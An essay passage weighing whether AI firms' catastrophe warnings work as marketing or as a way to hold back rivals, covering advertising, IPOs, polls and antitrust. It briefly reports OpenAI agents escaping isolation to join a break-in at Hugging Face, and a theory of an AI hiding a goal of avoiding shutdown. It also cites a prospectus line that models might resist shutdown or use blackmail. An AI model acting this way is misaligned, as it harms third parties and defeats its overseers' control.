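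The reports of the July break-in at Hugging Face are harder to read as advertising. According to a summary of them in Russian by Mikhail Karpov, a journalist at RTVI, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had less control over the timing of this news than an executive has over the timing of an essay, because another company was the victim and independent investigators confirmed the facts. The investigators also found that OpenAI had mistakenly given the agents many impossible tasks, which makes the company look careless. The agents' persistence and skill might still impress some readers, even though the agents did things OpenAI had not ordered.

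Amodei's essay leaves all three versions open. He published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and he and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This gives him a motive for opportunism. He had said similar things for years, which is evidence against deceit. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley already accused him of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He answered that people could verify some of his claims now and that others would depend on the future. His consistency is weaker evidence against opportunism, because he had made safety the centre of Anthropic's brand by November 2025, and a reputation for caution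 may have helped the company all along.

### Criti-hype

The idea behind the side-effect version is older than ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites Joseph Bernstein's earlier argument that the panic over disinformation on social media "supports Facebook's sales pitch". If a few targeted posts can swing an election, they can presumably also sell products. The article also quotes Brian Merchant, who applied this reasoning to OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times. He wrote that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

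Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, named the pattern criti-hype in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The definition contains two claims. A critic feeds on hype by accepting a company's boasts and objecting only that the power it boasts of is bad, and feeds hype if the audience comes away more impressed with the product. A reader can check the first claim by comparing the criticism with what the technology does. The second is a guess about audiences, and writers who use the word tend to take it for granted.

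Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a version of the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. According to Karpov, they hold that enthusiasts and alarmists say much the same thing, because both believe AI is all-powerful.

Richard Seymour used Vinsel's word in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay. Despite the title, he does not accuse anyone of lying, and he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon up. He disputes their theory of the danger, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The theory is that an AI can become very capable without becoming ethical, and that training may leave it with a goal its makers did not intend, such as not being switched off. The AI would then have a reason to hide that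 goal until it is strong enough to act.

Seymour replies that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. Researchers speak of its goals because doing so helps them predict what it will do. He thinks doomsayers go wrong, and engage in criti-hype, when they move from this harmless way of speaking to believing that the goals are real causes inside the machine, which can produce further goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources.

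The distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish as much as he needs. An AI agent can do damage without having desires in any deep sense. In July, OpenAI's agents, which had learned in training to be very persistent, could not complete their tasks and looked for ways round the obstacle. Calling this a goal or "an observed regularity" makes no difference to the company whose systems they entered. The distinction may matter for the larger forecasts, in which an AI acquires new aims over a long period, and Seymour is right that the observed behaviour does not prove the theory behind them.

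Seymour's account of motive is more useful. He argues that people who think a technology has a 10% chance of killing everybody can treat that risk as a reason to build it, because worse people will if conscientious people do not. A sincere believer can therefore warn of disaster while asking for money, since the danger is the reason to fund the careful builder. He points out that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. This is probably the clearest example of fear helping an AI company get started, although it attracted founders and backers rather than customers.

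### What the companies put in their advertisements

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, written for Fortune in October, Michael Serazio, chair of the communication department at Boston College, argues that warnings of danger make AI more appealing to buyers (Serazio, 2026). Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies whose business model is still speculative, he argues, and companies worth that much must be selling something equally powerful. In his view, nothing could be more powerful than a technology able to cause extinction, and one that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which makes his the side-effect version of the claim.

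The joke about emails rests on a weak argument, that anything able to end civilisation can also answer an email. An engineered virus might do the first and cannot do the second. The inference works only if the danger comes from general competence, as it does in Amodei's picture of agents that plan and break into computers together. Even then, an office needs software that does what it is told, and someone who warns of losing control over AI is suggesting that it is competent but might not obey.

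The economics writer Noah Smith had reached the opposite conclusion from Serazio's that spring. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave company. The oven cooks beautifully, but it also paralyses the buyer's whole family, and the company admits to a chance of something much worse. Smith argues that people do not want to buy something that will make them useless and might kill them. Both writers may be right if Serazio has in mind investors, who hope to own a share of the power, and Smith has in mind customers, who have to live with the product.

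If companies believed that doom sold products, it would probably appear in their advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He also describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and deals with a eulogy. He reads these as an attempt to make something artificial seem authentic enough to let into one's life. The advertisements suggest that companies want customers to see AI as a helpful presence in the home. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that extinction is part of the pitch, unless companies pitch AI differently to households and investors.

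Other accounts of the advertising match his description of its content. Mother Jones' *How chatbot ads distort reality* (2026) describes a seven-part OpenAI campaign in which a young man cooks pasta for a date, another strains to do a pull-up, and two teenagers try to fix their father's truck. Famous Campaigns' *Claude campaign imagines a dystopian ad-filled future* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first Super Bowl advertisements, in February, mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising into ChatGPT. The dystopia they showed was a chatbot that interrupts a personal conversation to sell something.

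One large exception is a commercial that Anthropic broadcast in July 2026, during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. It opens on a burning house. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a voice asking whether people can trust AI while software scans the faces in a crowd, then another asking who will hit the brakes, before the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions". Sam Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. The commercial shows that an AI company has paid to raise the possibility of mass death in its advertising.

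Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising* notes, however, that the commercial turns optimistic after the cemetery. It treats the commercial, along with one from Meta the same month, as an attempt to calm a public that had soured on AI. Anthropic presented its commercial as part of an initiative to understand people's hopes and concerns. On this reading, the audience was already afraid, and the company was offering itself as the one that takes the fear seriously. Landymore makes a similar but harsher point, that Anthropic feigns concern so that viewers will think it the good guy of the industry.

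Research on persuasion supports this order, a threat followed by reassurance. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In the early 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive such a message first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and then whether they can do anything effective about it. In her account, they tend to adopt a remedy if they see one, and otherwise manage their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is manipulative. Experiments, mostly on health campaigns, have broadly supported the idea that a threat persuades best when it comes with a remedy people can use.

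Most doom warnings do badly by this standard. In his essay, Amodei calls for outside evaluators, limits agreed between companies, and treaties, none of which a customer can buy. A customer can at most choose the supplier that seems most careful. That could favour Anthropic, but it doesn't make people want AI in the first place. It may not even favour Anthropic. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that talk of catastrophic risk reassured an audience that would have trusted Anthropic's motives anyway, and that the same talk may now be turning ordinary users against the company.

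Altman had described a better-constructed fear appeal in April 2026, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release because of its skill at hacking. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, announces that he is about to drop it, and offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers he chooses. Altman added that some of the safety concerns were real. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* ("Sam Altman compares the Mythos model to dropping a bomb") says 11 organisations had access to the model, including Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

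Altman's comparison is unfair in one respect, since other laboratories were going to build such models whatever Anthropic did. But it identifies a case in which danger is a reason to buy. A bank that learns a model can find unknown holes in its software will want that model to check its software first. Altman was talking about a competitor, and five months later his own company gave a similar warning about Astra's hacking ability while selling it to businesses. The marketing claim is most believable for warnings about hacking. It is harder to apply to warnings that AI could escape human control, because the seller has no protection to offer against that.

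### Selling shares

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting on the 2008 housing crash, thinks the warnings are really aimed at the stock market. The day after Amodei's essay, he wrote on X that initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public, need hype, and that telling people your product is so great it could be dangerous provides it. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es 'pura exageración y palabrería'* (2026) ("The AI giants' crisis is 'pure exaggeration and hot air'") reports the post, in which he also said that a slowdown would suit established firms facing competition. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S. on the AI apocalypse* explains that a company that says its technology might threaten humanity is also telling future shareholders that it has built something immensely powerful.

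That same weekend, Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because the concern about safety made this an "ill-advised moment" for an offering. This was a difficulty for Burry's argument, since a company stirring up fear to sell shares would be unlikely to give that fear as its reason for not selling them. Burry's answer was that delay buys time and makes the technology look so powerful that it calls for extraordinary precautions. But if both selling shares and declining to sell them count as hype, neither decision could be evidence against his argument, so the argument gives little information about either.

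Burry said that talk of slowing down might give the companies cover for a real slowdown in their growth while they put off their offerings. What happened later was roughly the reverse of what his explanation would lead one to expect. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, even though its growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter. OpenAI did postpone its offering, but The Paypers, citing a Reuters source, reports that it was telling investors in October that its growth had sped up since the launch of Astra. OpenAI's figures deserve some caution, though, because they were part of its pitch for funds.

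Burry also has a financial interest, since he makes money if AI shares fall. Asianet Newsable's *'Big Short' Michael Burry Says OpenAI, Anthropic Want To Join Big Tech's Oligopoly* lists his bets against Nvidia, Palantir, Oracle and others, and Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing About His AI Bear Case* quotes him as hoping that markets would "tank hard" and prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's offerings. If a financial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's warning, it is equally a reason to discount Burry's debunking. In September Burry had written that language models were not AI and that there was nothing to slow down, but in October he said the technology was improving and that his objections were financial.

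Two days before Amodei's essay, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic addressed this in October in its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It also wrote that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

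The prospectus does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, even though executives must answer in court for what they tell investors. American law punishes companies mainly for hiding risks, and a company that has warned of everything is hard to sue. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The document also contains some salesmanship, again pairing a threat with a remedy. The founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and Anthropic presented the offering itself, at $83 a share, as a step towards reducing the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the company suggested it was best placed to deal with AI risk.

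If warning of catastrophe generally raised share prices, other companies would presumably have copied it. Large companies do mention AI risks more than they used to. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 American companies for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. But about a quarter of all the companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business, so they can hardly have been advertising an AI product.

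The researchers then read 444 of these statements closely, from 50 companies. Most were about legal trouble and competition, and many were generic. The American securities regulator already suspects companies of using AI to impress investors, and has warned them about "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do. Its concern is with ordinary boasts about ability rather than with warnings of danger.

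Companies that make general-purpose AI are no more inclined to mention doom in their formal documents. *Unmitigated?* examined 200 large companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Among the 100 largest companies of all kinds, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The sample includes only companies that were publicly traded by December 2025, so it excludes Anthropic and OpenAI. The result counts against a general rule that warning of doom helps companies sell, but such warnings may still help one or two companies that have made caution their speciality.

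### Signs of an effect

An experiment could test the side-effect version directly, which a collection of commercials or a rising share price cannot do. Researchers would show two groups the same description of a model, add a warning from its maker for one group only, and then ask everyone how capable they think the model is, how far they trust it, and whether they would buy it or invest in the company. They would need all of these answers because a warning could easily make a model seem both more capable and less trustworthy.

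Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the market valued it at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Its valuation rose about 35% over a period that included Anthropic's June paper, the cemetery commercial and Amodei's essay, while the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 7%. Someone who believes the marketing claim could cite these figures as support.

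But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The company's value therefore rose by less than its sales did, so there is no extra growth in value for the warnings to explain. The value might have risen less without the warnings, or more, but these figures don't show whether the warnings had any effect.

Investors seem to have made the reported changes to Anthropic's valuation in response to its finances and the stock market. In early October, about three weeks after the essay, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and then to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4% on 5 November. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, suggested that some of the demand came from people who did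 not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

Sales of Astra are no easier to interpret. OpenAI told investors that after the launch its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion. Customers had heard in August that the model was worrying enough to slow down, and they bought it anyway, so the warning evidently did not ruin the launch. But they were also getting a better model, and OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models, so nobody can separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the product.

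Anthropic's listing allows a somewhat better test. While the company was private, its value changed only when it raised money, every few months. Its shares now trade daily, so an economist can compare how they and other technology shares move after each warning. Amodei's second essay on slowing down, published on 30 November, was an early chance to do this. A single case would prove little, since other news affects the price on the same day, but a dozen might show whether investors treat such warnings as good news.

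### What the warnings may cost

Some people in the industry think that talk of doom is bad for business. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, asked industry leaders in April 2026 to tone down their language. His request would have worked against any campaign of fear OpenAI was running that spring. Executives were facing personal attacks at the time. In the interview about Mythos, Altman said that "doomer" talk had not helped, and suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for a recent attack on his home.

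Many Americans are worried about the technology these companies sell. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and cites a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew found that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of this group felt that way, according to Karpov. Karpov also reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries, published on 22 September. Only 36% of Americans who had heard of AI thought it would mostly help their country, compared with 93% in China and 91% in Vietnam. The survey also found that 74% of Americans were worried about AI, the highest share in any country surveyed.

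Karpov thinks money explains Americans' fear of AI better than the warnings do, though a critic might point out that Americans hear the most about doom and are the most afraid. A programmer or lawyer in a rich country stands to lose a well-paid job, whereas a young person in Lagos or Hanoi may see AI as a way to get ahead. Americans also have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. The surveys measure worry but not its causes, and much of it may come from jobs and data centres. Still, they make it hard to believe that years of warnings have left the public eager to buy AI. Marketing Brew's *Consumers are sick and tired of hearing about AI all the time* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of consumers in an international Harris poll regarded AI as largely a "marketing ploy". The question was about AI as a whole, so the result does not show how many would say the same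 of warnings.

Amodei's call for a slowdown also led to a lawsuit later in September, when four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the firms had formed a cartel to move more slowly. Karpov points out that the complaint identifies no product that the companies delayed. The subscribers' lawyer agrees that AI might kill everyone and objects only to competitors settling the matter among themselves. President Donald Trump called the proposed slowdown an unhealthy conspiracy against AI. An executive looking for easy publicity could have sought it in ways that did not lead to a cartel lawsuit and a dispute with the president.

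In its prospectus, Anthropic listed its public positions on AI safety and regulation among the threats to its business, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* ("Anthropic goes public and warns investors"), which draws on Politico. The company wrote that these positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. It had already been through one such conflict, when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk because it refused to allow the use of its tools in some offensive operations. That episode shows the harm Anthropic can suffer from restricting what customers do with its tools, but the harm from its warnings is harder to isolate.

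The listing drew protesters in New York and at Anthropic's headquarters, where Coxon demanded a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. An open letter that week urged people to reject what its signatories called Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The protesters and signatories took the danger very seriously, and their concern had turned them against the company.

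## Whether warnings and calls for a slowdown hold back competitors

A warning that frightens customers away could still benefit a company if it persuades a government to write rules that hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself. Marciniak said he could "definitely" lean towards this competition claim. It requires legislators to believe the warnings, but not buyers, so the weak evidence that fear sells AI has little bearing on it. The claim depends on which rules the companies want, whom those rules would bind, and whether anybody could enforce them.

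### How a rule can hurt rivals

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this theory of regulatory capture to answer President Trump's question about when the leaders of an industry ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. On Stigler's account, they seek rules that impose burdens on others.

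A rule can hold back competitors even if it costs its supporters money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $10 million a year on audits. A company with 100 million customers pays 10 cents per customer, and a rival with 5 million pays $2. If prices then rise by 50 cents and no customers leave, the large company gains 40 cents per customer and the small one loses $1.50. The large company has this advantage because the audit cost is fixed. The advantage disappears if the cost rises in proportion to the number of customers, and it reverses if the law exempts the small company.

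Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, explained in 1983 how such rules win political support. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit because legal sellers are closed. A politician can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. The two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists may be sincere and even right about alcohol.

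Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies Yandle's model to Amodei but says that in his case "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same". Amodei's own theory of how Anthropic does good makes this plausible. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company recruits good people and its rivals copy its practices to keep up. He writes that this works better if the careful company leads. Someone who believes that can sincerely favour a rule because it keeps Anthropic in front. Outsiders would then find it hard to separate the moral motive from the commercial one, and perhaps he would too.

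### Outside evaluators

The first part of Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. Fox LA's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could take over the internet within a year* reports that Anthropic promised them office space, access badges and company laptops. According to Financial Express, they would have tools and access similar to those of the company's own risk staff and could publish important findings about incidents and practices. Anthropic could remove commercially sensitive material, among other things, and a company can describe much of its work as commercially sensitive.

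Anthropic alone bears the cost of an outside evaluator until other companies hire one too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to do the job. That $200 million a year is about 0.4% of the $50 billion annual revenue rate that OpenAI reported after launching Astra, but it would be 40% of sales for a company that sells $500 million a year. A law that made every company buy the same service would therefore burden smaller developers far more, but Amodei asks governments to impose the requirement only on frontier companies, and a smaller company has less for an evaluator to watch.

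If the state extends Anthropic's voluntary constraint to a rival, and the rival has to pay the same proportion of its revenue, the extension only removes the disadvantage that Anthropic took on by volunteering. Il Foglio is therefore not quite right to argue that such an extension turns the constraint into a competitive advantage. Anthropic gains an advantage if inspection hurts the rival more, for instance because the rival has more to hide. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, might have feared that, yet Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

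The evaluators themselves would gain influence, and critics question their independence. The American Conservative points out that METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further and treats the whole field of AI safety as a tool of Amodei and his associates. The ties are a good reason for a regulator, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators, but they don't show that METR would use its access against Anthropic's competitors.

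Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Under a weaker scheme without such penalties, evaluators might improve Anthropic's reputation, but they could not slow down a rival or threaten anyone's business.

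### An agreement among American companies

Under the second part of the plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Financial Express describes one version, a series of checkpoints. If a model became able to escape common security measures, for example, its maker would have to show that it was unlikely to break out and take control of other computers. Amodei also suggested limits on inputs, such as computing power and the use of AI to build AI, though he conceded that companies could get round those limits more easily.

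Who gains depends on the kind of limit. A checkpoint stops whoever reaches it first, which in September 2026 would probably have been Anthropic or OpenAI, while the companies behind keep catching up. A limit on the rate of progress keeps the leader ahead, because all companies may improve only at the same speed. A cap on computing power would favour whichever company gets the most out of each chip. The critics' case is much stronger against the "speed limits" on self-improving AI in Amodei's November proposals than against the mandatory testing he also proposes, which works like a checkpoint.

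In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic can read this as a promise to keep the leaders where they are. It also describes an ordinary collective action problem, in which each company would slow down if the others did but fears losing customers if it slows alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to moderate it. He grants that the concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

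Antitrust law is an obstacle to such a pact because it forbids most agreements between rivals not to compete. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that the law might prevent an agreed pause. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

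Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which enforces US competition law, was suspicious of such requests. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies asking for regulation were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Such competition gives the leading developers a motive to restrain it, but it also makes any agreement between them hard to keep.

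Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, worried about the companies outside the agreement. According to Infobae's *Las empresas de IA prometieron frenar juntas* (2026) ("The AI companies promised to brake together"), he told the American broadcaster NPR that when dominant firms close a market, small rivals can only sell themselves or disappear. Tom's Guide also reports his view that antitrust law should not let large AI companies coordinate in ways that shut out cheaper competitors. The founders of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objected too. One of them, Aidan Gomez, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies could not be allowed to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has its own interest in the matter, but a smaller competitor is well placed to know which rules would hurt it.

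The strongest objection to the waiver is that safety talks may not need one. The Indian Express reports that several experts pointed to an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities allowing companies to share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for an exemption. If they are right, a waiver would add little except permission to agree on pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but Amodei had said openly that he wanted limits on pace.

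### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four chatbot subscribers who accused the AI companies of forming a cartel filed their lawsuit on Friday 18 September in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies mostly reached their agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They trace the agreement to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

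*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would require a waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs can use the first statement to argue that the companies knew of the legal problem and the second to argue that they went ahead regardless. But the companies may answer that their executives only agreed with an essay, without agreeing to do anything.

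The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. This is consistent with American law, which generally lets companies lobby for a rule that would ruin a rival. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign for laws against the trucking firms that competed with them, even if they meant to hurt those firms. But a private agreement to compete less is generally illegal, even if its members think it will save lives. In 1978 the Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, though the society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe designs.

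The lawsuit also alleges harm to subscribers, who say they will wait longer for improvements they are paying for, whereas the competition claim concerns harm to rivals. A private pact would normally help rivals outside it, because they could catch up while its members held back. It would hurt them only if the government made its terms compulsory, or if its members used it for something else, such as denying rivals chips or customers. A successful lawsuit would prove collusion, but not that the companies were trying to eliminate competitors.

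The companies did not behave much like a cartel soon afterwards. On 22 September, Infobae reports, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at prices 20% below its previous model's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day at half the price of their predecessors. Sol cost $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) it received and $10 per million it produced, while Opus 5.5 cost twice as much for both. The price cuts are good evidence against an agreement on prices but weaker evidence against one on capabilities, which is what Amodei had proposed, although Opus 5.5 did beat Astra on some programming tests.

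Tom's Guide reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks that technology executives are too naturally competitive to form a cartel like the oil exporters', and that Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part of one". Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition gives the competition claim some support. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders and would suffer if a rule kept companies in their current positions, and a slower race would need less of Nvidia's hardware. But if the slowdown had been purely voluntary, Zuckerberg could have welcomed it and overtaken everyone, so his resistance makes most commercial sense if he expected the rules to become compulsory.

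### Agreement with other governments

Only the third part of the plan openly aims to hold back competitors, specifically Chinese ones. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping as large a lead over it as possible. According to Financial Express, he proposes tighter controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and action against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. He believes these measures could widen the American lead considerably over three to five years.

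Chinese developers and the American companies that sell them chips would be hurt most. American laboratories would gain, since Chinese models put pressure on their prices. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in July 2026 in which Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheaper competitors to the leading models. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, was also due to become open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. Burry thought a slowdown would protect the established firms from this competition.

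The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made the same accusation on behalf of China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes it as calling the plan an attempt to restrain China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Anthropic probably wouldn't deny wanting the technological barriers. Its representative Tarun Chhabra, citing national security, told the American Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He also said that in September 2025 Anthropic had become the only frontier company to refuse customers majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever in the world they were. That policy gives up sales, so it fits a belief about security better than a simple wish for profit.

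However, the policy fits poorly with a slowdown. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's plan with a mathematical model of a race between two countries, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In "Subversion", one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. Amodei would prevent this by restricting chips. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and a smaller supply of chips does not have that effect. If the model is right, Amodei spends too much of his essay on holding China back and too little on persuading it that the danger is real.

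Amodei describes four levels of agreement between countries. They might ban particular uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, test models for serious risks before release, limit how fast AI improves itself, or slow all development. A weapons ban would give no company much advantage. A worldwide slowdown could give the leading companies a large one, but Amodei considers it unlikely soon because every country would be tempted to cheat.

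### What the companies have supported in actual bills

If the competition claim is right, the leading companies should have supported strict laws, especially ones with high fixed costs for everyone, but their record is mixed.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all small developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it.

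California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. That summer, Anthropic had also campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban would have spared the company a good deal of regulation.

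OpenAI's position on regulation has varied with time and place. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models, a barrier critics would expect an established company to want. But OpenAI was also lobbying the European Union to lighten its AI Act, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A company using regulation to shut out rivals would not normally campaign to weaken it. The strongest evidence that OpenAI has sought to hold back competitors dates from March 2025, when it described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and asked the American government to support bans on Chinese models. That proposal would have removed a competitor directly, though OpenAI justified it by the danger of Chinese state influence rather than by a warning of doom.

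By 2026 Anthropic was publicly asking for stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. In November, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block even the training of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

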